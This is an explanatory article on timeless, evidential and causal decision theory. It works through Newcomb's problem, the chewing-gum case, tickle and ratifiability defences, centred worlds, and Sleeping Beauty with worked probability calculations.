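# Timeless decision theory and evidential decision theory with centred worlds

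## Newcomb's problem and two ways of valuing an act, 1969 to 1981

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose choices others can predict or copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) as a rival to the two theories philosophers had debated since the 1970s. A timeless agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation that produces its decision. It therefore takes into account every place where that computation runs, including the reasoning of anyone who has predicted its choice.

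The two older theories are evidential decision theory (EDT), under which you choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your doing it, and causal decision theory (CDT), under which you choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky argued that timeless decision theory (TDT) does better than both. Whether it improves on EDT depends in part on what an evidential agent may be unsure about. A person can know every fact about the layout of the world and still not know which individual in it he is, or what time it is. Philosophers represent this uncertainty with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with an individual and a time marked to represent who and when you are. An evidential agent with this uncertainty sometimes chooses exactly as a timeless agent would, and in those cases it is unclear what TDT adds.

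All three theories took shape around one puzzle.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already studied you and predicted your choice. She put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

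| | Million in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked his readers to have enormous confidence in the predictor but didn't specify how accurate the predictor was. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) assume 90% accuracy so that they can do calculations.

The argument for taking both boxes is that you do better whether or not box B contains the million. If it does, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it doesn't, two-boxing gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. An act dominates its rival if it has a better outcome in every state of the world, and the dominance principle is to choose the dominant act. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds an imaginary friend who has looked inside box B and wants you to do well. She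 would advise you to take both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing. You know this without asking her, so it hardly matters that she is imaginary.

But dominance reasoning only works when the states are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore shouldn't study. His mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when studying makes it more likely. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about Newcomb's problem made the same objection to two-boxing. They argued that whether the million is in the box is not probabilistically independent of what you do, because learning that somebody took one box makes it far more likely that his box was full.

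Schmidtz and Wright show that dominance depends on how the states are described. They relabel the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and $0 if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither act pays more in both columns, so neither dominates, even though the problem is the same.

Which columns you should use depends on what "independent" means. The relabelled states are probabilistically independent of the act, because the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever act you choose. They are not causally independent of it, because the prediction already exists and your choice now makes it true or false. The contents of the box are causally independent of your act but not probabilistically independent, since your act has no influence on them but is excellent evidence about them. Schwarz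 traces the whole split between the theories to this difference. Requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the act leads to EDT, and requiring them to be causally independent leads to CDT.

### Two formulas

Evidential and causal theorists both think an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probability to use.

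Evidential value: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Causal value: U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

In both lines, a is the act, o is a possible outcome, u(o) is how much the agent values that outcome, and Σ is the sum over all outcomes. P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a, which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). To find it, the agent conditions on a, which means he supposes that he does a and revises all his other probabilities to match, including those of whatever led him to do it. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o when somebody intervenes to set a directly, as an experimenter would.

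Yudkowsky borrows the do-notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node carries probabilities for its values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. A small example has a single arrow, from rain to wet pavement. It rains on 20% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If you see that the pavement is wet, you condition on that observation. Rain and wetness occur together with probability 0.18, and wetness without rain with probability 0.08, so the chance of rain is now 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. If you instead empty a bucket of water over the pavement, you model this by deleting the arrow that leads into "wet", setting the node to "wet", and leaving everything upstream unchanged. The chance of rain stays at 20%, but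 the wet pavement still has its usual downstream effects, such as being slippery.

In Newcomb's problem the upstream node is your state of mind when the predictor studied you. Arrows run from it to your choice and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. If you condition on your choice, you learn something about your earlier state of mind and so about the box. Intervening on the choice instead cuts its one incoming arrow, so you learn nothing about the box from it.

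With dollars as the measure of utility, the evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An evidential agent takes one box, because its expected value is much higher. The 90% has to be the chance of a given prediction given your act. Schmidtz and Wright report that Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 that "right 90% of the time" could just as naturally describe the chance of your act given the prediction, and the two need not be equal. The predictor can also be much less accurate. If she is right with probability p about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two are equal at p = 0.5005, so the evidential agent takes one box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, as long as p is above that value.

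The causal calculation needs one more number, the agent's probability that the million is in box B. Call it q. Intervening on the act leaves q where it was:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

At q = 0.5, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking two is worth $501,000. Two boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so the calculation restates the dominance argument. In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor has never been wrong, and he sets q at zero because an agent who knows that he reasons causally should expect the box to be empty. He remarks that to an evidential theorist, the argument for taking both boxes is "the cleverest argument ever devised for predictably losing $999,000".

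CDT was formulated with conditionals before it was formulated with interventions. Richard Jeffrey had given the evidential formula its standard form in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter that its conditional probability be replaced with the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen one box". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and introduced the letters V, for an act's value as news, and U, for its efficacy in getting the agent what he wants. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and David Lewis in 1981 did without the conditionals. They sorted the possible states of the world by what the agent cannot influence, or by how the things he cares about depend on his acts, and averaged over these with probabilities that do not change with the act. All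 these versions, as well as the one with interventions, favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Lewis wrote that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", since the one-boxer arranges to receive good news about money that is already in the box or already not in it. An exercise in Schwarz's chapter sharpens the charge. Before you choose, the predictor threatens to show you what is in box B unless you pay her $100,000. An evidential agent should pay. Once he has seen the contents, he will take both boxes whatever they are, so letting her show him amounts to two-boxing, which is worth $101,000 in expectation with a 90% accurate predictor. Paying her and then one-boxing in ignorance is worth $800,000. One-boxers must therefore accept the strange result that they should pay a large sum to avoid learning something that bears directly on their decision. They usually reply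 that they, unlike two-boxers, leave with the million.

Schmidtz and Wright suspect that taking one box appeals to people partly because they aren't sure that their choice can't affect the contents. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that it couldn't. Someone who can't rule out an effect has a causal reason to take one box, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the choice determines what is in the box is enough to offset the sure $1,000. But the puzzle as Nozick stated it excludes that doubt, and many people still want to take one box.

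### The gum and the gene

EDT suits a convinced one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, but its answer looks foolish in a family of more ordinary cases. Nozick gave one in 1969, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who didn't. The disease goes with an inherited bent for academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but he realizes that choosing athletics would be evidence that he isn't Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis.

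In a later version by Gibbard and Harper, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do such things tend to lose their thrones, but because they lack charisma, not because of the deed. The name "Solomon's problem" comes from this version. In the most familiar version, a gene or lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky replaced the cigarettes with chewing gum because smoking does cause cancer and readers find it hard to forget this.

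In his version, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50 far more often than people who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum itself helps protect against abscesses, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria that cause them.

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
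| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing is the dominant act, since it lowers the death rate with the gene and without it. Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, but these cannot be right. Chewers are a mixture of people who die at a rate of 89% and people who die at a rate of 8%, and no such mixture averages 90%. Nor can a mixture of 99% and 11% come to 10%. The repair is easy. Suppose that 90% of chewers carry the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. The overall rates that replace the paper's figures are then:

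P(death | gum) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

P(death | no gum) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

Chewers still die about four times as often as non-chewers, which is all the story needs.

Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and assume that nobody cares about gum for its own sake. Then V(gum) is 0.191 and V(no gum) is 0.802, and the evidential agent leaves the gum alone. His supposition that he chews travels back up the arrow to the gene and raises its probability to 0.9. The causal agent cuts that arrow, so for him the gene keeps the probability it has in the general population. If half the population chews, that is 0.5:

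P(death | do(gum)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

P(death | do(no gum)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

This makes U(gum) 0.515 and U(no gum) 0.45. The causal agent chews, and he would chew however common the gene was.

It is hard to disagree with him. You have either had the gene since birth or never had it, so refusing gum gives up real protection just to avoid evidence that you have the gene. Chewing is bad news because it is evidence of the gene, but it doesn't cause you to have it. EDT therefore appears to give the wrong answer unless its defenders have a reply. Some offer the "tickle defence", on which an agent who notices his own craving for gum already has the bad news and learns nothing more by chewing.

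The close match between Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum case is a difficulty for one-boxers. A gene leads to both the chewing and the abscesses, much as an earlier state of mind leads to both the choice and the prediction. In both cases the dominant act is evidence of something bad that it does not cause. Gibbard and Harper concluded that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Solomon's, and that the dominant act is right in both. One could also consistently take one box and forgo the gum. But Yudkowsky finds that people commonly want to take one box and chew the gum, and neither formula gives both choices the higher value.

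Nozick was a two-boxer, but he did not think he had settled the matter. He suspected that an adequate solution would go much deeper than his own, and he warned against treating an unclear case like a clear one merely because nobody has yet identified the difference. So he asked one-boxers who agree that one should perform the dominant act when the link runs through a gene what about the predictor could justify rejecting it.

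## Self-knowledge as a defence of evidential decision theory, 1981 to 2023

The gum case counts against EDT only if deciding to chew gives a person new evidence about his genes. According to the tickle defence, which some evidentialists put forward in the early 1980s, it doesn't, at least if he knows his own desires. The gene presumably influences chewing by causing a craving, which carriers can feel before they decide, so the decision adds no evidence about whether they have the gene.

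Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with a little finger that tickles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Your choice of boxes is correlated with the contents, but the tickle screens off one from the other, so once you know whether your finger tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about the money.

### Conditioning on the craving

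Yudkowsky's gum case has no figures for cravings, but we can add some that fit. Suppose that half of a group of 3,600 people carry the gene, and that 17 in 18 carriers and 1 in 18 non-carriers crave gum. Suppose also that 95% of people with the craving chew gum and 5% of people without it do, whether or not they carry the gene.

| | Gene, chews | Gene, abstains | No gene, chews | No gene, abstains |
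|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 1,615 | 85 | 95 | 5 |
| No craving | 5 | 95 | 85 | 1,615 |

As before, 90% of chewers carry the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. But among the 1,710 people who crave gum and chew it, 1,615 are carriers, which is 94.4%. Among the 90 who crave it and abstain, 85 are carriers, which is also 94.4%. An agent who feels the craving should therefore give the gene the same probability whatever he does:

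P(death | gum, craving) = 0.944 × 0.89 + 0.056 × 0.08 = 0.845

P(death | no gum, craving) = 0.944 × 0.99 + 0.056 × 0.11 = 0.941

For an agent without the craving, the figures are 0.125 with gum and 0.159 without. EDT now recommends gum in both cases, using ordinary conditional probabilities and no causal diagram.

The calculation works only if the gene influences the choice solely through the craving and the agent knows whether he has the craving. Many influences on choice are harder to notice than a craving. Yudkowsky later built a case called Newcomb's Soda around this worry.

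Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), defended EDT without relying on a noticeable sensation. He assumed that a common cause can bring a rational person to an act only by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the agent believes this too. What the agent has to know is then a proposition T that describes his beliefs and desires. Philosophers call T a "metatickle". Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the derivation. If A is the act and C the common cause, Eells's assumption is:

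P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so it follows that:

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

An agent who is certain of T learns nothing about C from what he does.

### Learning from a tentative decision

Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes the procedure Eells proposed for how an agent comes to know T when introspection doesn't reveal it. The agent works out the evidential values and leans towards one act. He treats this leaning as evidence about himself, recalculates, and continues until his probabilities and leanings stop changing.

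In the gum case, an agent who can't feel his cravings starts with a probability of 0.5 for having the gene. The naive calculation favours abstaining, so he leans that way. If he takes the leaning as a sign that he is like other abstainers, his probability for the gene falls to 0.1. Suppose that once he knows his leaning, the act itself gives him no further evidence about the gene. Chewing now gives him a 16.1% chance of death and abstaining 19.8%, so he switches to chewing. The new leaning raises his probability for the gene to 0.9, but his chance of death is still lower if he chews (80.9%) than if he abstains (90.2%), so his decision to chew is stable, and it is the right one.

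Along the way, though, his probability for the gene has gone from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.9 only because he thought about gum. It is doubtful that he should revise so sharply. The chewers in the study chewed because of a craving, while he is inclined to chew because of a calculation, so their 90% figure may not apply to him.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem makes a similar revision look absurd. You want popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for you to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that you would go to the lobby only under its influence. Going would be excellent evidence of popcorn, so it has the higher evidential value. As you lean towards going, you raise your probability that there is popcorn, and going looks better still. You end up confident that there is popcorn, though you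 began with good reason to think there was none. Sobel concludes that even if deliberation always made acts independent of states, it could leave you with the wrong probabilities. Eells denied that this was a genuine counterexample.

In some problems, the procedure may never settle. One is Death in Damascus, which Khan adapts from Gibbard and Harper. Death has predicted whether Tereza will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for her there. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1.

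| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

If she treats her leaning as evidence of where Death is, she should flee when she leans towards staying and stay when she leans towards fleeing. An agent who switches fully to the better act at each step will go back and forth for ever.

### Why Eells took both boxes

Eells believed that taking both boxes is correct in Newcomb's problem, and he argued that EDT, properly applied, agrees. The predictor based her forecast on your earlier state of mind. By his assumption, that state can affect your choice only through the beliefs and desires you have when you choose. If you know what these are, your choice gives you no further evidence about the earlier state, and so none about the prediction. You then assign the same probability to the million whichever act you consider, and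 EDT favours taking both boxes, as CDT does. The defence of EDT in the gum case therefore gives up one-boxing, which had attracted many people to EDT.

The defence requires you to know how you reason from your beliefs and desires, as well as what they are. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both want money and believe the predictor to be 90% accurate, yet the predictor still tells them apart because they reason differently. Eells had set aside the possibility that the common cause affects how an agent reasons. In a passage that Khan quotes, he held that the agent believes this influence is too small to matter, because his training and the rest of his make-up will overwhelm it. That is plausible for a gene that makes people like gum, but much less plausible for a predictor, whose whole task is to work out how you will decide.

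Suppose you also know your decision rule. Your choice then follows from things you know, but you may not have worked out what it is, just as you can know two large numbers without knowing their product. Until you work it out, your choice is still evidence about what the predictor foresaw. Once you have worked it out, you have already decided, so the knowledge that would screen off the prediction completely seems to come too late to help you decide.

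Richard Jeffrey replied in 1981 that an agent acts on the beliefs he has at the end of deliberation, so it doesn't matter if his act was informative at the start. He also proposed choosing only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally decided on it, no alternative has a higher evidential value. Suppose you have finally decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem. You are now nearly sure that the box contains the million. If taking both after all would be a slip, unrelated to anything the predictor saw, it is no evidence that the box is empty, and it pays $1,000 more. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, but two-boxing is.

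The ratifiability defence depends on a slip between decision and act being uninformative. Bas van Fraassen described two prisoners who reason alike, each of whom might fail to carry out his decision. Each gets four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever would stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too. So even if a prisoner supposes that he has decided to confess, not confessing is evidence that he will serve one year rather than four. Knowing his own beliefs and desires doesn't help, since the slips don't come from them. Jeffrey conceded that ratifiability gives the wrong answer in this case.

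Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), dropped the assumption that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, but they still had to assume that slips are random with respect to the outcome. They argued that an agent who believes otherwise shouldn't regard his problem as one for a theory of rational decision, at least to the extent that something besides his reasoning settles what he does. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), finds this too convenient. He argues that as long as the slips don't make one act inevitable, the prisoner still has a decision to make and should be able to use a theory of decision to make it. Armendt seems right, since people often make decisions they may fail to carry out.

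### Deliberation as a process

At first, neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how deliberation produces the self-knowledge they relied on. Brian Skyrms proposed a model in 1982, but it didn't support them. In his model, the probability that the agent will take both boxes rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls while one-boxing has the higher value. Skyrms also assumed that the chance of the million given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing converge as the agent becomes certain of either act.

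Since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the gap between these two chances is more than 0.001. An undecided agent who starts with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has a gap of 0.8, so he moves towards one-boxing. As he becomes surer, the gap shrinks, and he stops when it reaches 0.001. If, for illustration, the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is his probability of two-boxing, he stops when p is about 0.0003. He is then almost certain that he will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent ends up certain of two-boxing only if he starts out almost certain of it.

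Eells responded in 1984 by adding an urge to decide, which would push the agent out of this indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's hurry isn't among the beliefs and desires that EDT uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why a hurried agent would take two boxes instead of one.

Huttegger's own models keep Skyrms's rule for how the choice probability moves and replace his other assumption. The two chances now approach each other throughout deliberation, however sure the agent is of his choice, and once they are equal they stay equal. In the simplest model they always add up to 1, so an agent who starts at 0.9 and 0.1 passes through these stages:

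| Chance of the million if he takes one box | Chance if he takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two values are equal. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, because the act and the contents of the box are still correlated and further reflection may turn up something relevant. Any further narrowing of the gap favours two boxes. The agent may lean heavily towards one box for a time, but he ends up certain that he will take both. In a second model the two chances vary separately, so his final beliefs about the million can differ, and he may even be certain that it isn't there, but he still takes both boxes.

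This result holds for a wide class of models, but it assumes that thinking about yourself makes your act independent of the prediction. Huttegger doesn't claim that it always does. Once acts and states are independent, EDT obviously recommends the dominant act, and the model also shows that the agent won't get stuck on the way. He calls the proposal modest and restricts it to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. If you think the predictor knows more about how you decide than you do, you may never come to see your act as independent of the prediction, and you may end up taking one box.

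David Lewis objected in 1981 that a theory of decision should also serve people who don't know themselves so well. Huttegger answers that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. That is reasonable, but it leaves a difficulty about timing. A predictor can be ahead of you just by finishing your reasoning before you do, even if she knows of no hidden influence on you.

Khan also shows that closing the gap doesn't reconcile the theories in every case. In Death in Damascus, fleeing is better when the chance that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays and the chance that he is there if she flees add up to less than 0.9. If both chances move towards their average at the same speed, their sum never changes, so Tereza's initial beliefs determine her choice. If she begins with 0.01 and 0.99, she stays. James Joyce's causal theory of deliberation instead has her flee with probability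 0.474. Huttegger's agent reaches that number only along a specially chosen path, which Khan thinks looks forced.

### Keeping the link to the predictor

Some evidentialists don't want to reconcile EDT with CDT. Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), uses the tickle defence in the smoking case but still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that the defence works for smoking because the lesion plausibly acts through desires the smoker already knows about. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma may resemble each other in how they reason or carry out decisions, rather than in their desires. Even a player who knows his own desires perfectly can then learn about the other's choice from his own. With the stakes of Newcomb's problem, cooperating has the higher evidential value once the chance that they choose alike exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as for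 one-boxing.

Self-knowledge also leaves some less welcome correlations in place. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who predicts well and writes to a homeowner only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. She pays even if she knows herself perfectly, because the correlation comes from the blackmailer's rule for sending letters, not from her desires.

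A defender of EDT who wants to chew the gum and take one box therefore needs the right amount of self-knowledge. The agent must know enough about his beliefs and desires to screen off the gene, but be unsure enough about where his reasoning will lead that his choice is still evidence of the prediction. This is a natural description of someone who is still deciding. But if the gene affects how people reason, the defender must treat it like the predictor, and would then have to not chew the gum.

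## Centred worlds and what an evidential agent learns from "I do this", 1979 to 2010

An agent can know her beliefs, her desires and the way she reasons, and still not know who she is. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, made this point with two gods who inhabit the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which possible world is theirs, so they know every fact about what the world is like, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them discovered that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would learn something without ruling out any possible world.

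Lewis had previously taken the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. He now argued that this account fails for some beliefs, in which a person ascribes to himself a property, such as living on the tallest mountain, that others in the same world may lack. Lewis called such beliefs *de se*, or "about oneself". John Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume, raises the same problem. Heimson and Hume each believe that they are Hume, but only Hume is right. They lived in the same world, so if their shared belief were only about which world is actual, they would both be right or both be wrong.

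A critic might say that the gods are ignorant about the world after all. Perhaps there is a second possible world just like theirs, except that the gods have traded places, and the god on the tallest mountain doesn't know which of the two worlds is actual. Lewis replied that even if the god knew this, he still wouldn't know which of the two mountains in his world he lives on. Some philosophers remain unpersuaded. Builes notes in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* that Robert Stalnaker argued in 2008 that ordinary possible worlds are enough to describe such beliefs.

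The same thing happens with time. An insomniac may know which night he lies awake, where he is, and that he wonders all night what time it is. At 3:49 he still doesn't know that it is 3:49.

Lewis found a way to represent this ignorance in an earlier proposal by W. V. Quine. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in the dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants or fears these worlds. Quine suggested marking a point inside one of the cats. The cat then wants such a world if the mark is in the safe cat and fears the same world if the mark is in the other.

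Philosophers now usually mark an individual and a time instead of a point, and call the result a centred world. A set of centred worlds is a centred proposition. In Meacham's (2006) example, to believe that it is 9 a.m. is to believe that your own centred world is one whose marked time is 9 a.m. *De dicto* propositions, which only describe the world, are a special case because they contain either all of a world's centres or none of them. According to *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), Andy Egan calls these the "boring" centred propositions.

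### Expected value for someone who could be either of two people

Lewis asked what happens to decision theory if all beliefs are *de se*, and answered "very little". Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and the rest stays as it was. For EDT, with w for the world, i for the individual and t for the time, this gives:

V(a) = Σ P(w, i, t | I do a now) × u(w, i, t)

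Lewis uses Perry's example of Lingens, an amnesiac who knows that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one in the Stanford library and the other in the Widener Library. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. In a world where both men go down, only the man at Stanford escapes, so this one world contains both a good case and a bad case for Lingens. If he is 60% sure that he is at Stanford and cares only about his own escape, he should go down, which gives him a 60% chance of escaping instead of 40%.

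An agent may instead care about how the world turns out, whoever she is in it. A Lingens who cared equally about both men, and was sure that the other would choose as he did, would be indifferent between up and down, since exactly one of them would escape either way. For such an agent, utility depends only on the world, and the formula becomes simpler:

V(a) = Σ P(w, i, t | I do a now) × u(w) = Σ P(w | I do a now) × u(w)

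The last sum runs over ordinary worlds. The only centred part left is the condition "I do a now", so the sum depends on what the agent learns about the world from that condition.

Suppose two duplicates sit in identical rooms, each with a button. A charity receives 10 if both press and nothing otherwise. Each press costs 3, and both agents care only about the total.

| | The other presses | The other doesn't press |
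|---|---|---|
| I press | 10 − 6 = 4 | −3 |
| I don't press | −3 | 0 |

Neither agent knows which room she is in, but each knows that the other is in the same state of mind and weighing the same considerations. "I press" therefore makes it nearly certain that the other presses too, and likewise for "I don't press". Pressing is worth about 4 and not pressing about 0, so an evidential agent presses. She still presses if the duplicates match only 95% of the time, since pressing is then worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 3 = 3.65 and not pressing is worth −0.15. Even if she knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice is still evidence about the other's, as long as she hasn't yet worked out what they lead her to do.

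A causal agent assigns a probability q to the other agent pressing, and q stays the same whatever she does. Pressing is worth 7q − 3 and not pressing is worth −3q, so she presses only if q is above 0.3. If two causal agents each expect the other not to press, neither will press, and the charity gets nothing even though both predicted correctly. A timeless agent would treat both choices as the output of a single computation, so like the evidential agent she would compare 4 for both pressing with 0 for neither pressing.

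The word "I" matters because the agent can't replace it with a description. Suppose she considers "the person in room 1 presses" instead. She doesn't know whether she is that person, so she doesn't know whether pressing her own button would make it true. With exact duplicates in identical rooms, the mistake would go unnoticed, because a press in either room is equally good evidence about the other. But suppose something in room 1 that neither agent can notice makes its occupant a little keener to press. Both press with probability 0.45, neither does with probability 0.45, only the person in room 1 does with probability 0.09, and only the person in room 2 does with probability 0.01. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in either room, then:

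P(both press | the person in room 1 presses) = 0.45/0.54 = 0.83

P(both press | the person in room 2 presses) = 0.45/0.46 = 0.98

P(both press | I press) = 0.45/(0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.46) = 0.90

She should use 0.90, since "I press" is the only one of the three conditions that she knows her choice will satisfy.

### Sleeping Beauty

The duplicates know how many of them there are. If the number depends on something an agent is unsure about, she also has to decide whether finding herself in her situation is evidence about it. Philosophers usually discuss this with a puzzle from Elga's (2000) *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and after the Monday waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty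 knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Elga answers 1/3. Beauty could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, because the two wakings feel the same and happen in the same world. The two tails situations are therefore equally likely. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then. If they did, and Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin would be fair and not yet tossed. Elga thinks her answer should be the same if they tossed it earlier. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday, so each of the three situations has a probability of 1/3. Repeating the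 experiment many times would give the same figure, since about a third of all the wakings would follow heads.

Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty was sure on Sunday that the researchers would wake her, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. He divided the remaining 1/2 equally between the two tails situations. Awkwardly, if Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007), Bostrom adds that Lewis treats "it is Monday" as evidence about the coin but gives no reason why "I am now in the experiment" shouldn't count as evidence too.

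Bostrom also rejects Elga's answer. If tails meant a million extra wakings instead of one, Beauty would, by the same argument, give heads a probability of 1 in 1,000,002, which is startling confidence about a fair coin. The argument doesn't depend on amnesia either. Bostrom replaces the Tuesday waking with a newly created person whose experiences Beauty couldn't tell from her own, and Elga's steps still lead to 1/3.

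If Elga is right, Beauty should change her mind about the coin without learning any new fact about the world or suffering any lapse in her reasoning. He therefore thinks Lewis was too quick to say that centred worlds change decision theory "very little", since they require at least one new rule for revising beliefs. That rule alone doesn't settle how Beauty should bet, because an evidential Beauty takes her bet as evidence of how she bets on the other day (Conitzer 2015, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*).

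### Three rules for counting observers

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three general rules that multiply each world's prior probability by some factor and then rescale the results to sum to 1. An observer-moment is one observer at one time. Let n be the number of observer-moments in a world that have exactly your evidence, and N the world's total number of observer-moments.

The self-indication assumption multiplies each world's prior probability by n, the number of observers in your situation. The self-sampling assumption has you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. If this class includes all observer-moments, the factor is n/N, the share of them that have your evidence. If it is the minimal class, which includes only observer-moments with your evidence, the factor is 1 for every world that contains at least one and 0 for the rest, so you rule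 out the worlds in which nobody has your evidence and keep the relative probabilities of the others.

These rules follow from different views about how you came to be the observer you are. If you think you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers, and equally likely to be any one of them, the factor is N × n/N, which is n. If you think your existence was guaranteed in either world, but you could still have been anyone in it, the factor is n/N. If you think "I" refers to the particular observer you are, you could not have been anyone else, so neither factor applies and you get the minimal rule.

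In Beauty's case, n is 1 after heads and 2 after tails, and the two outcomes have equal prior probabilities. With the wide class, her answer depends on the number of observer-moments outside the experiment. If there are k of them, the factors are 1/(k + 1) for heads and 2/(k + 2) for tails, and the probability of heads is (k + 2)/(3k + 4). This is 1/2 when k is 0, 3/7 when k is 1, and very close to 1/3 when k is large.

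| Rule | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling, wide class, nobody outside the experiment | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Self-sampling, wide class, very many others outside it | about 1/3 | about 1/2 |
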